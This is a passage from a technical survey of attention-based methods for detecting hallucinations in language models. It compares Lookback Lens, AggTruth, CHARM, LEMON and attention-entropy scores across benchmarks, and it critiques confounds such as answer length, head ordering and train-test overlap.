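To get the examples, Chuang and colleagues had the model summarize 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles and answer 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Each question came with three documents, and only the middle one contained the answer. GPT-4o then judged each response and marked the unsupported phrases. It accepted 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers.

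Human raters agreed with GPT-4o on 97% of 70 summaries and 94% of 50 answers, but they saw its verdict before giving their own, which may have influenced them. In a later study with similar labels, Matys and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a human expert on 75 samples and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, which is good but imperfect agreement after correcting for chance.

Chuang and colleagues tested the detector in two ways. With predefined spans, it has to distinguish the phrases that GPT-4o marked as hallucinated from the faithful text around them and from wholly faithful responses. With sliding windows, it scores every run of eight tokens, and a window counts as hallucinated if it overlaps any part of a marked phrase. Only the sliding-window test is realistic, because someone using a detector doesn't know in advance where the errors begin and end. The table shows AUROCs, with a classifier on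 the model's hidden states (the vectors that pass between its layers) for comparison.

| Detector | Trained on | Spans, same task | Spans, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | Questions | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.661 |
| Lookback Lens | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.853 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | Questions | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
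| Hidden states, layer 28 | Summaries | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.952 | 0.588 |

The cross-task AUROCs on predefined spans, 0.853 and 0.820, suggest that the lookback ratio is a general signal, but they may partly reflect differences in span length and position. The faithful spans include whole answers and everything before the first error, while the hallucinated spans are marked phrases, so the two groups probably differ in both respects, and the lookback ratio depends on position. On windows of equal length, the cross-task AUROC drops to 0.66, though part of the drop must come from windows that mix faithful and unfaithful tokens.

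The same-task results for windows are probably too high. In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) split the same data again so that no text appeared in both the training and test sets, and scored single tokens instead of windows. Lookback Lens then reached 0.71 on questions and 0.72 on summaries, or 0.72 and 0.74 after tuning. The classifier that uses the hidden states of layer 28 fell further, from above 0.95 to 0.72 and 0.70. Single tokens may be harder to score than windows, but a fall this large suggests that overlapping text had helped both classifiers.

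Chuang and colleagues also moved the detector from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to the 13-billion-parameter one. The larger model's 1,600 heads have no obvious pairing with the smaller model's 1,024, so they ran both models on the same texts and fitted a linear regression that predicts the smaller model's lookback ratios from the larger model's. This step needs example texts but no labels.

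On predefined spans, the transferred detector scored 0.735 when trained on questions and tested on summaries, and 0.782 in the other direction. A detector trained on the larger model itself scored 0.840 and 0.843. On windows, the transferred detector scored 0.588 and 0.605, almost the same as the larger model's own detector (0.604 and 0.608), and neither was far above chance.

The score still has some practical use. Chuang and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model generate eight continuations of eight tokens each, kept the one that Lookback Lens rated most faithful, and repeated this until the summary was complete. On XSum, GPT-4o accepted 58.6% of the summaries, compared with 49.0% for ordinary decoding. The same procedure with hidden-state classifiers gave 47.5% to 48.9%, so choosing among eight candidates did not help without a good score.

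### Heads of opposite sign

Lookback Lens fits positive weights to some attention heads and negative weights to others. More attention to the context raises the predicted chance that the text is faithful if the head has a positive weight, and lowers it if the weight is negative. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the positive heads link the output to the document and the negative heads keep the output consistent with itself.

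A training-free detector that simply averages the lookback ratio across heads may cancel the signal. Suppose one head has a ratio of 0.6 on faithful text and 0.4 on hallucinated text, while another has 0.3 and 0.5. Their average is 0.45 in both cases. Subtracting the second head's ratio from the first's gives 0.3 for faithful text and −0.1 for hallucinated text, but this requires knowing which head to subtract.

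Chuang and colleagues retrained the detector on subsets of heads to measure how much each group contributes. The table shows the AUROC on predefined spans when the detector is trained on question answering and tested on summarization. With all 1,024 heads, the AUROC is 0.853.

| Heads kept | 10 heads | 50 heads | 100 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weights of either sign | 0.712 | 0.823 | 0.828 |
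| Most positive weights | 0.651 | 0.749 | 0.754 |
| Most negative weights | 0.595 | 0.675 | 0.744 |

A mixture of signs works better than either sign alone. The signal is spread through the model, since no block of four layers matches the full set. Layers 13 to 16 alone reach 0.812 and layers 17 to 20 reach 0.808, compared with 0.644 for the next four layers and 0.696 for the first four. The middle layers are also the best in the other direction, from summaries to questions.

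These results don't prove that the negative heads attend to the document more during hallucinations. In a regression with many correlated inputs, a head can get a negative weight because it corrects for another head, even if its own ratio is higher on faithful text. Matys and colleagues found that the heads were highly correlated in their own attention data. They also compared each head's average context share on faithful and hallucinated text. In most combinations of model and dataset, the share was higher on faithful text, and in some it was higher for almost every head.

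On that evidence, a plain average would often keep the signal rather than cancel it. But context share falls as the output grows, which weakens the comparison. If errors tend to come late in a response, almost every head will have a lower share on them because of their position alone.

### The ratio without a classifier

In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of the lookback ratio without a classifier. They averaged the ratios of at most ten heads and used the average as the score. They used labels only to choose the heads, with about 150 labeled examples from each source.

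The test data came from HaluBench, a benchmark that combines answers from six sources, including biomedical questions (CovidQA and PubMedQA), financial filings (FinanceBench) and reading comprehension with arithmetic (DROP). The attention weights came from running the finished answers through Qwen3-8B, an open model. The table's rows show the data used to choose the attention heads, and its columns show the data used to test the score.

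| Heads chosen on | RAGTruth | CovidQA | PubMedQA | FinanceBench | DROP | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| CovidQA | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| PubMedQA | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| FinanceBench | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| DROP | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| HaluEval | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
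| All six | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The average scores 0.88 on RAGTruth when the heads were also chosen there, but its mean is 0.51, which is chance, on the five sources not used to choose them. Using labels from all six sources doesn't help, since the mean in the last row is 0.48.

Some results are far enough below 0.5 to be informative. The heads chosen on CovidQA score 0.31 on RAGTruth, so reversing the score would give 0.69. Each source has only 138 to 166 test examples, but 0.31 is below 0.5 by about twice the typical margin of error of 0.09. The relationship between these heads' attention and unfaithfulness is reversed between two sets of question-answering data, and a fixed formula cannot adapt to that. Methods that choose heads with few or no labels are meant to avoid this problem.

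Averaging over all heads avoids having to choose heads, but the direction still matters. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) compares the plain mean of source attention over all heads with a weighted sum, where each head's weight depends on how well it separates faithful from hallucinated answers in the labelled training data. On RAGTruth, the weighted sum's AUROC was 0.43 to 0.52 higher than the plain mean's, depending on the model.

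Better weighting alone cannot explain gains of that size. With Pythia-1.4B the gain was 0.52, and an AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the plain mean scored at most 0.48. Singh and colleagues' full detector, which combines eighteen kinds of signal, reached 0.82 with that model on the test set. If the weighted sum alone did no better, the plain mean scored at most 0.30, and reversing its sign would have given a score of at least 0.70.

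The formula for the weighted sum supports this explanation. Its weights are all positive, so every head counts in the same direction, and a single sign, also learned from labels, sets that direction. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from the sign.

The plain mean may thus be a fairly good score once someone knows whether high source attention indicates hallucination or faithfulness. Singh and colleagues don't state which they assumed. A result below 0.5 matches the hypothesis if they counted high source attention as a sign of hallucination, but contradicts it if they counted high source attention as a sign of faithfulness.

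### Attention on the passage alone

To make their detector, AggTruth, less sensitive to changes in the instructions or the question, Matys and colleagues use only the attention that falls on the passage. AggTruth summarizes this attention in one of four ways, each giving one number per head and token:

- *Sum* is the context share of the passage.
- *CosSim* is the average cosine similarity between the head's attention over the passage and that of the other heads in its layer. Matys and colleagues expected heads to become more alike when the model has no clear focus.
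- *Entropy* measures how widely the attention spreads.
- *JS-Div* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions, between the head's attention and the average for its layer.

A logistic regression then scores windows of eight tokens, as in Lookback Lens. Matys and colleagues tested four models and added XSum and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-2-7B when the training and test tasks differ.

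| Detector | Questions to XSum | Questions to CNN/DailyMail | Summaries to HotpotQA | Summaries to Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, retrained | 0.643 | 0.681 | 0.523 | 0.521 |
| AggTruth Sum, all heads | 0.582 | 0.697 | 0.722 | 0.660 |
| AggTruth Sum, selected heads | 0.670 | 0.710 | 0.724 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 0.625 | 0.629 | 0.707 | 0.628 |

When trained on summaries and tested on questions, Lookback Lens performs close to chance, whereas the original study reported 0.66. The classifiers that Chuang and colleagues published did no better, scoring 0.506 on both question sets. Frasca and colleagues got 0.62 with their own split of the data, so the transfer seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Transfer may be weak because the ratio depends on $m/N$. Answers and summaries differ in length, so the same context share can produce different ratios in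 the two tasks.

AggTruth's advantage over Lookback Lens is less certain when the detectors are trained on question answering and tested on summarization. Matys and colleagues tried several ways of selecting heads and reported the one that did best on the test sets, so the selected-head row is optimistic. With all heads, AggTruth does worse than Lookback Lens on XSum. In the other direction, selecting heads makes almost no difference, so AggTruth's advantage doesn't depend on it.

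Of the summaries, JS-Div did best for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and Sum did best for Gemma-2-9B. Matys and colleagues recommend Sum as the default because it is the most stable across models and the fastest to compute. The simplest statistic, context share, thus performs well compared with more elaborate ones, though it was always used as the input to a fitted classifier.

Huang and colleagues also measure only attention to the passage, but their attention ratio, the renormalized weight described earlier, discards the total attention the passage receives. Renormalizing removes the effect of attention sinks elsewhere in the prompt, but a comma or line break inside the passage can still receive a large share of the remaining weight.

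Huang and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.99 for a logistic regression that uses this ratio to tell the passage tokens that form the correct answer from the other passage tokens. They used only questions that the model answered wrongly without the passage and correctly with it. Trained on one of six question-answering datasets, the classifier worked almost perfectly on the other five, and 100 training tokens were enough for an AUROC of 0.96. Because the model answered every question correctly when given the passage, the test shows only that attention can locate the words a model is about to copy, not that it can detect hallucinations.

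They then used the classifier to correct the model's output. At each step, their method raises the probability of the passage tokens that the classifier selects, and raises it more when the model is uncertain. The rate of exact matches with the reference answer rose by 17.67% for base models but only 2.25% for models trained to follow instructions. Heavy attention to a passage token may not mean that the model used it.

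### Learning from the whole attention map

The lookback ratio reduces hundreds of weights to one number per head. Frasca and colleagues tested how much information this discards by training a neural network on the weights themselves. Their method, CHARM, treats the text as a graph in which each token is a node. An edge connects two tokens if at least one head's attention weight between them exceeds 0.05. The edge stores each head's weight, with weights of 0.05 or less set to zero. Each node combines its own information with that of the earlier tokens it attends to and passes the result to the next layer of the network.

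Frasca and colleagues prove that CHARM can approximate the lookback ratio as closely as desired, provided it keeps every edge. Each edge is marked to show whether the earlier token belongs to the prompt or the response. One layer of the network can therefore add up the attention weights on prompt and response tokens separately, divide each sum by the number of tokens in that group, and form the ratio.

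In most of the experiments, CHARM drops edges whose attention weight is below a threshold. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a 400-token document gives each token at most 0.0025, far below the threshold, so CHARM mostly uses sharp peaks of attention. Dropping the weaker edges has little effect on detection. On Natural Questions, the area under the precision-recall curve, which emphasizes the rare hallucinated tokens more than AUROC does, was 40.1% with the threshold at 0.001, 40.3% at 0.05, and 38.4% at 0.5, where each head can keep at most one edge per token. The useful information therefore seems to lie in the largest weights rather than in the total over the document.

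CHARM improves only slightly on the lookback ratio. On single tokens, it reached an AUROC of 0.748 for questions and 0.754 for summaries, compared with 0.719 and 0.744 for the tuned Lookback Lens. Lookback Lens transferred better from questions to summaries (0.686 against 0.641), but CHARM transferred better from summaries to questions (0.655 against 0.620).

Applying a detector to a new model is a harder test. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared the lookback ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on the same hallucinated token. Both models have 32 layers of 32 heads, and the correlation across the 1,024 pairs of heads in matching positions was 0.04. For example, head 13 in layer 30 had a ratio near the maximum in Llama-2 and close to zero in Mistral.

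This is unsurprising, because the order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary. A layer multiplies each head's output by that head's block of a matrix and adds up the results. If two heads swap places along with their blocks, the model computes the same function. A weight fitted to head 13 of one model therefore has no particular meaning for head 13 of another.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues designed a network, LEMON, whose output doesn't depend on the order of the heads. They trained it on five models and tested it on the sixth, holding out each model in turn. The table shows mean AUROCs on RAGTruth's three tasks.

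| Detector | Mean AUROC on an unseen model |
|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.515 |
| Lookback Lens after matching heads between models | 0.571 |
| CHARM | 0.481 |
| Hidden states | 0.514 |
| Token probability | 0.598 |
| LEMON | 0.694 |
| LEMON without token probabilities | 0.656 |
| LEMON with token probabilities but no attention | 0.645 |

Lookback Lens and CHARM both score at chance, so neither learned a pattern more general than one tied to head positions. LEMON shows that several models do share a pattern. But LEMON also receives the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens, and part of its success comes from these. It still scores 0.645 without attention, so attention adds about 0.05.

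### The same networks on closed-book errors

No experiment with the lookback ratio covers closed-book factual errors. Without a document, the ratio could only compare attention to the question with attention to the answer written so far. CHARM and LEMON don't need a document, and their developers tested both on questions that a model must answer from memory.

Frasca and colleagues trained CHARM on Mistral-7B's answers to questions about movies. Using attention alone, it reached an AUROC of 0.803, better than the best hidden-state classifier (0.770). A logistic regression on simple averages of tokens' attention to themselves reached 0.786. Attention weights therefore carry information about factual errors, at least for a classifier trained on labeled errors of the same kind. However, the pattern may not be the one that accompanies contextual hallucinations.

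LEMON provides a more direct test, because Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it only on RAGTruth, where every prompt contains source material. They then tested it, without retraining, on Mu-SHROOM and PsiloQA, where models answer from memory. Across ten model-dataset pairs, LEMON averaged 0.677, nearly as high as on RAGTruth, while token probability alone averaged 0.538. LEMON did worse than token probability only for Phi-4-mini.

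Some of what LEMON learned from contextual hallucinations thus carries over to closed-book factual errors. Closed-book prompts have no document, so what carries over cannot be a fall in the share of attention on the context. LEMON also uses token probabilities, so the result doesn't isolate attention, and each test set has only 53 to 100 responses. The result is better evidence that both kinds of error share a sign of uncertain text than that both involve neglecting a source.

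### Getting hold of the weights

Most systems never store the attention weights, which take up about a gigabyte for a single 32-head layer at 4,000 tokens and grow with the square of the length. Fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention, which combine the steps of the calculation in one GPU program, avoid storing them by processing the text in small blocks and keeping only running totals. These kernels return each head's output but not its weights, so AggTruth cannot run with them, as Matys and colleagues note. LEMON needs a slower method of computing attention for the same reason. On one example with Llama-2-13B, extracting the weights and running the monitor added 6% to 8% to the generation time.

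Volodichev and colleagues found that a fused kernel can compute the context share while it reads the scores $z_j$. The kernel keeps the highest score so far, $m$, and the running sum $\ell = \sum_j e^{z_j - m}$. It needs only one more running sum, $A$, of the same terms for document tokens only. Whenever a higher score $m'$ appears, the kernel multiplies both sums by $e^{m-m'}$. At the end, the context share is $A/\ell$.

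In the six-token example, the kernel might first read three document tokens with scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0. Their terms are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so both sums are 1.75. The other three tokens each add 0.25 to $\ell$, but only one of them belongs to the document. $\ell$ ends at 2.5 and the document sum at 2.0, which gives the correct share of 0.8.

Computing the entropy requires one more running sum, that of the attention-weighted scores, because the entropy equals $\ln \sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_j a_j z_j$. In the example, this is 2.30 − 0.69 = 1.61 nats, as before.

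On an H100 GPU, computing the statistics used by five published detectors in every head of Qwen3-8B added 16% to the processing time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. The implementation works on complete responses and cannot yet compute the statistics during generation.

Outsiders can't access the weights of a closed model such as GPT-4, but a detector can instead use the attention of an open model that processes the finished answer together with its source. Singh and colleagues call such open models proxy analyzers. They tested seven, from 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters, on RAGTruth, whose responses come from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and four open models. The best AUROC for each analyzer was between 0.81 and 0.84, so size made little difference.

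These scores come from an ensemble of trained classifiers that combines eighteen signals. Besides attention, the signals include word overlap with the source, answer length and the output of a separate hallucination detector. Source attention per head accounted for about half of the feature importance in one of the classifiers.

Singh and colleagues also claim that detection works equally well for every generator, but this is untested. Their processed data did not record which model wrote each response, and they formed the "generator" groups artificially, with 377 responses in each. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark not used in training, all seven readers scored 5 to 8 percentage points below MiniCheck in balanced accuracy. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to training on sources cut to 1,200 characters, while the benchmark's sources average about 3,000.

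A reader's attention shows how the reader processes a finished sentence next to the source, but it cannot show whether the writer attended to the source when it chose the words. Suppose a model gives a date from memory and the date also happens to be in the document. The writer's context share may have been low, but the reader can find the matching date and attend to it. The reader's attention may be the better guide to whether the document supports the answer, but it is not direct evidence of source detachment in the writer. Chuang and colleagues used only text that the model had written itself because they expected its attention to be more meaningful there.

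Rereading also lets a classifier easily learn shortcuts from the text. Volodichev and colleagues found that the answer's word count alone gives an AUROC of 0.970 on the unfiltered HaluEval data, so Singh and colleagues' scores of 0.997 and above on HaluEval may partly reflect such shortcuts.

Volodichev and colleagues ran such a check on their own readers, four Qwen3 models with a logistic regression on seven attention features. The baseline was a classifier given the words of the answer but not the source. On RAGTruth questions, attention was clearly better, scoring 0.84 to 0.86 compared with the baseline's 0.73. On the filtered HaluBench data and on TRIVIA+, another benchmark of answers based on documents, attention scored 0.63 to 0.67 and the baseline 0.66.

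The seven features were picked from 22 candidates by removing the least useful one at a time, using training data from TRIVIA+. The candidates included four versions of the lookback ratio, all of which were removed. The remaining features measure how concentrated the attention is, including its entropy, and the share that goes to the first token.

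## Attention entropy with a passage in the prompt and without one

The lookback ratio requires a document, but attention entropy can be computed for any text. The same formula can therefore score answers that should follow a passage and answers that the model must recall from memory. Aiersilan computed the same entropy score on four datasets, only one of which supplies a passage. The score did well on that dataset and poorly on the other three. Because the datasets also differ in other ways, this result does not establish that entropy detects contextual hallucinations but not closed-book factual errors.

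### One score on four datasets

Aiersilan tested three instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each ran in a compressed form that stores most parameters in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, so the whole experiment fits on one graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Every dataset provides up to 400 items, about half of them true and half false:

- *HaluEval-QA* has questions with a passage, a right answer and a hallucinated answer. Aiersilan puts the passage in front of the question.
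- *TruthfulQA* has questions whose wrong answers resemble common human errors. Aiersilan uses the correct choice and one incorrect choice, picked at random.
- *FEVER* has claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes. The model gets the claim without the Wikipedia text.
- A synthetic set has statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets. For example, "The capital of France is" continues with either "Paris" or "Berlin".

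The model processes each prompt together with an answer from the benchmark in a single pass, instead of generating its own answer. The score is the attention entropy of the last answer token, averaged over the heads of the first, middle or last layer. A high score counts as a sign of hallucination.

The table gives the AUROC of the best of the three blocks, with that block's name in brackets. For comparison, the last column gives the range across the three models for linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the hidden state of the same token, again at the best layer.

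| Dataset | Passage | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA | Yes | 0.941 (first) | 0.902 (first) | 0.866 (first) | 0.997–0.998 |
| TruthfulQA | No | 0.603 (last) | 0.581 (last) | 0.489 (middle) | 0.904–0.915 |
| FEVER | No | 0.686 (middle) | 0.580 (middle) | 0.609 (last) | 0.921–0.960 |
| Synthetic | No | 0.639 (last) | 0.774 (middle) | 0.683 (last) | 0.998–1.000 |

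With the best threshold, which Aiersilan chose on the same items, the score classifies 80% to 86% of HaluEval-QA items correctly but only 52% to 60% of TruthfulQA items. The probes do well on all four datasets, so the models' hidden states contain information that separates true from false answers, but average attention entropy captures little of it without a passage.

With 200 true and 200 false items, the AUROC of a useless score has a standard error of about 0.03, and the best of three such scores would average about 0.52. Qwen's 0.489 on TruthfulQA is therefore no better than chance. The other AUROCs without a passage are high enough to suggest a weak signal. No block is best on every dataset, so a detector with one fixed block would have a lower AUROC than the table shows on at least some of them.

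The synthetic facts provide the cleanest evidence on closed-book errors, because the true and false versions differ in one substantive token and so have almost the same length. Mistral's 0.774 suggests that attention can be more diffuse after a false statement even when the prompt contains no passage. The effective sample is smaller than 400, because the four lists hold only 78 facts. One true and one false version of each makes 156 items, so the rest must be repeats or rewordings. Even if only 78 pairs are independent, 0.774 would be about six standard errors above chance. The repeats matter more for the probes, whose near-perfect scores on this set may partly come from having the same facts in the training and test data.

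### What the first block can respond to

Aiersilan explains the contrast by whether the passage supports the answer. If it does, attention concentrates on the relevant tokens and entropy is low; otherwise attention has no such target and spreads out. The other three datasets have no passage, so the difference mostly disappears. Not all studies that measure how far attention diverges from an even spread find that errors come with diffuse attention, but the explanation is plausible for this task.

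The trouble is that the score works best in the first block, and it does so in all three models. At that point, the model has not yet combined any token with its context. Each token has only its own vector, which the model looks up in a table. *LaCache*, a method for speeding up text generation, exploits this: as *LaCache* (2026) explains, the operations that produce the first layer's queries and keys act on each token separately. The score that the last answer token gives to token $j$ in the first block is therefore

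$$z_j = f(w_T,\, w_j,\, T-j)$$

where $w_T$ is the last answer token, $w_j$ is the token it attends to, and $T-j$ is the distance between them. The rest of the sentence around $w_j$ has no influence on the score.

The information available to a first-block head is too limited to judge most answers. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) includes a question asking for the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative" and the hallucinated one is "Labour Party". To check either answer, a model has to establish who opened the centre and then find that man's party. A first-block head can respond to the word "Conservative" in the passage, but not to whom the word describes.

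The two answers in a pair share a passage and a question, so their first-block entropies can differ only because of their last tokens, their other tokens, and the distance from the last token back to the passage, which grows with the answer's length. None of these depends on whether the passage supports the answer, except through words that the answer shares with the passage.

Word matching could support a weaker version of the explanation, but the direction of the entropy difference depends on how the head works. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, the right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the wrong one is "U.S. Highway 70". The passage contains the number 60 twice and never mentions 70. If a head attends only to earlier copies of the current token, "60" has two targets and an entropy of at most ln 2 (0.69 nats), while "70" has no targets, so its attention may spread over the whole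 text. That fits Aiersilan's result. If the head instead splits its attention evenly over all copies, including the current token, the entropy is ln 3 (1.10 nats) for "60" and zero for "70", so attention is more diffuse for the right answer.

The first block gives the best entropy score. If attention does concentrate on supporting evidence, the effect should be at least as clear in the middle block, where the model has had more layers to connect the question with the passage. The probes on HaluEval-QA also peak in the middle or later layers. The middle block might do worse because attention sinks in deeper layers lower entropy regardless of the evidence, or because averaging over heads dilutes the signal from the few that look up facts. Neither reason explains how entropy in the first block could show whether the passage supports the answer.

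The table also lists only the best block, so it omits the first-block scores on the other three datasets. Those scores can't be higher than the listed ones, but they could be well below 0.5, which would mean a strong signal in the opposite direction. Aiersilan's histograms make this unlikely, because the true and false items overlap substantially at all three blocks.

### Longer wrong answers

Li and colleagues took HaluEval's questions, passages and right answers from HotpotQA, but had ChatGPT write the wrong answers. ChatGPT wrote plausible but false answers in two ways, then selected the more convincing version. Its instructions included the passage and the right answer, and allowed the false answer to have "about 5 more words" than the right one.

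The resulting difference in length is large. According to *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), HaluEval's right answers are 11.6 tokens shorter on average, and always picking the shorter answer is right 95.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only which words occur in the answer, without the question or passage, reaches an AUROC of 0.966, higher than any of Aiersilan's entropy scores. *Reasoning Errors* excluded HaluEval from its experiments for these reasons. It doesn't name the HaluEval task behind the figures, but Volodichev and colleagues' word-count result on HaluEval is consistent with them.

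Length alone can raise entropy, since the maximum is $\ln T$ for a text of $T$ tokens. Suppose the passage and question are 100 tokens long, the right answer 3 and the wrong answer 15. A head that spreads its attention evenly has an entropy of ln 103, or 4.63 nats, at the end of the right answer and ln 115, or 4.74 nats, at the end of the wrong one. The difference is small, but AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every prompt and answer had these lengths, the AUROC would be 1, even though the head attends no more to the evidence than to any other tokens.

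Prompts vary in length, however, which weakens the effect. If half the prompts have 80 tokens and half have 120, the right answers end at token 83 or 123 and the wrong ones at token 95 or 135. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. With more varied prompts, the AUROC would be lower still. The growth of $\ln T$ can therefore contribute to Aiersilan's result, but it probably can't produce an AUROC of 0.94 by itself.

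The wording of the answers may matter more. In Li and colleagues' example, the right answer is a single content word, "Conservative". If ChatGPT's longer answers are more often full sentences, many of them will end in a period. Comparing the scores would then mean comparing attention from a period with attention from a noun. In the first block, the last token determines the query, which affects every weight in the distribution. Aiersilan doesn't report a check on final tokens or a baseline that uses only answer length.

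A result for word overlap shows how easily such differences can imitate a signal about the passage. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, scored HaluEval-QA answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the text of two passages matches in the same order. It involves no language model, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.817, and *more* overlap with the passage indicated a hallucination. If the passage has $n$ words, the answer has $k$, and their longest common sequence of words has length $c$, the score is

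$$F = \frac{2c}{n+k}$$

With a 60-word passage, a correct one-word answer copied from the passage scores 2/61, or 0.03. A wrong 12-word answer, with only half its words matching the passage, scores 12/72, or 0.17. The fully supported answer scores lower because it is short.

The length problem also appears outside HaluEval. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found that hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0 in 15,443 pairs of answers about financial filings. Wrong answers also tend to be longer than correct ones when models answer from memory. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on questions from three datasets, with no passage and with five examples of short answers in the prompt. Answer length alone detected errors with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.73. Scores meant to measure something else also correlated strongly with length. The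 EigenScore, which measures how much the model's hidden states vary across sampled answers, had a correlation with length of 0.83 in one model and 0.89 in the other.

A difference in length would affect entropy even more without a passage. With a 20-token question and the same answers as before, the maximum entropy rises from ln 23 to ln 35, an increase of 0.42 nats instead of 0.11. Aiersilan doesn't give the answer lengths for TruthfulQA or FEVER, and the answers in each synthetic pair are almost the same length by design. The strong result on HaluEval-QA and the weaker one on synthetic facts could therefore come from the passage, the form of the answers, or both.

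### Answers the model did not write

Aiersilan calls this set-up the paired-label protocol. The benchmark supplies one true and one false answer to a prompt, and the detector has to tell them apart. This gives balanced groups and avoids having to judge free-form answers. But, as with the proxy analyzers, the attention only shows how a model responds to a finished answer it did not write.

That response could reflect unfamiliar wording, which may change a model's attention whether or not the content is true. The model might never have produced ChatGPT's answer itself. Aiersilan's comparison doesn't include the probability that the model assigns to each answer, which would be a useful baseline for this.

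The protocol also puts sampling methods at a disadvantage. Aiersilan tested two. INSIDE, the method behind the EigenScore, samples ten continuations of the prompt and measures how much their hidden states vary. Self-consistency samples five and checks how much they agree. On the four datasets, INSIDE scored 0.433 to 0.529, and self-consistency scored 0.425 to 0.541.

These numbers are weak evidence about either method, because the samples depend on the prompt and not on the supplied answer. If "Paris" and "Berlin" follow the same prompt, both get the same score, apart from random variation in the samples. Each score then occurs once among the true answers and once among the false ones, so the two groups have identical distributions and the expected AUROC is exactly 0.5. Aiersilan acknowledges the mismatch, but describes the diversity of the samples as only weakly related to the truth of the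 supplied answer, when the two cannot be related at all for pairs that share a prompt.

The results therefore can't show whether attention detects errors better than sampling does. They also include no test of semantic entropy, which other studies compare with attention by type of error. Comparing attention with sampling requires answers generated by the model under test. *CHORD* (2026) gets such answers by having the model answer each HaluEval-QA question from the passage. It uses the benchmark's hallucinated answer only to help grade the model's answer, and never includes it in the prompt.

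### The missing experiment

Isolating the effect of the passage would require scoring the same questions and answers with and without it. HaluEval stores the passage separately, so this comparison only requires leaving it out in one condition. A third condition, with an unrelated passage of the same length, would remove the evidence while keeping the total length constant. The right and wrong answers should also match in length, style and final token. The table shows the AUROC that each explanation predicts.

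| Explanation for high entropy | Original answers, relevant passage | Original answers, no passage | Original answers, unrelated passage | Matched answers, relevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The passage doesn't support the answer | High | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | High |
| The answer is longer or worded differently | High | High | High | Near 0.5 |

Word matching would produce the pattern in the first row unless the wrong answers also use words from the passage. An experiment could control for word matching by using another name or number from the same passage as the wrong answer, so that the model can attend to a copy of either answer. First-block entropy should then lose most of its signal, while a score that reflects real support should keep it, probably in a later block.

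Matched pairs are rare in HaluEval. If the 95.9% figure holds for the question-answering task, the wrong answer is the same length as the right one or shorter in up to about 400 of its 10,000 pairs. VitaminC, which pairs claims with evidence, may be a better source. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* describes VitaminC's wrong options as minimal edits of the right ones, and the shortest-answer rule scores 23.2% on them, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Leaving out the evidence would turn the same claims into a closed-book test.

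The same study also found that the model's hidden states for a fixed statement fell in different regions depending on whether the surrounding context supported or contradicted it. This comparison didn't include attention entropy.

The experiment wouldn't have to be large. With 200 right and 200 wrong answers in each condition, the difference between two AUROCs near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, or less if the conditions use the same items. That is precise enough to detect a drop from 0.9 to 0.6, which is about the size of the contrast between Aiersilan's datasets.

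## Studies that disagree on whether errors come with diffuse or concentrated attention

Using attention entropy without training requires deciding in advance whether diffuse or concentrated attention signals an error. Aiersilan chose diffuse attention, which fitted the HaluEval-QA results, but in translations detached from their source, attention is concentrated on a few source tokens. Recent studies of decoder-only models also disagree about which pattern signals an error, even for questions asked without a document.

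### Divergence from an even spread

One measure of concentration is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a head's weights and an even spread, which van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, computes for every head. With $T$ readable tokens, it equals the amount by which the entropy falls short of its maximum:

$$D = \sum_j a_j \ln(T a_j) = \ln T - H$$

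The divergence is 0 when attention is spread evenly and $\ln T$ when one token gets all of it. In the six-token example it is 1.79 − 1.61 = 0.18 nats.

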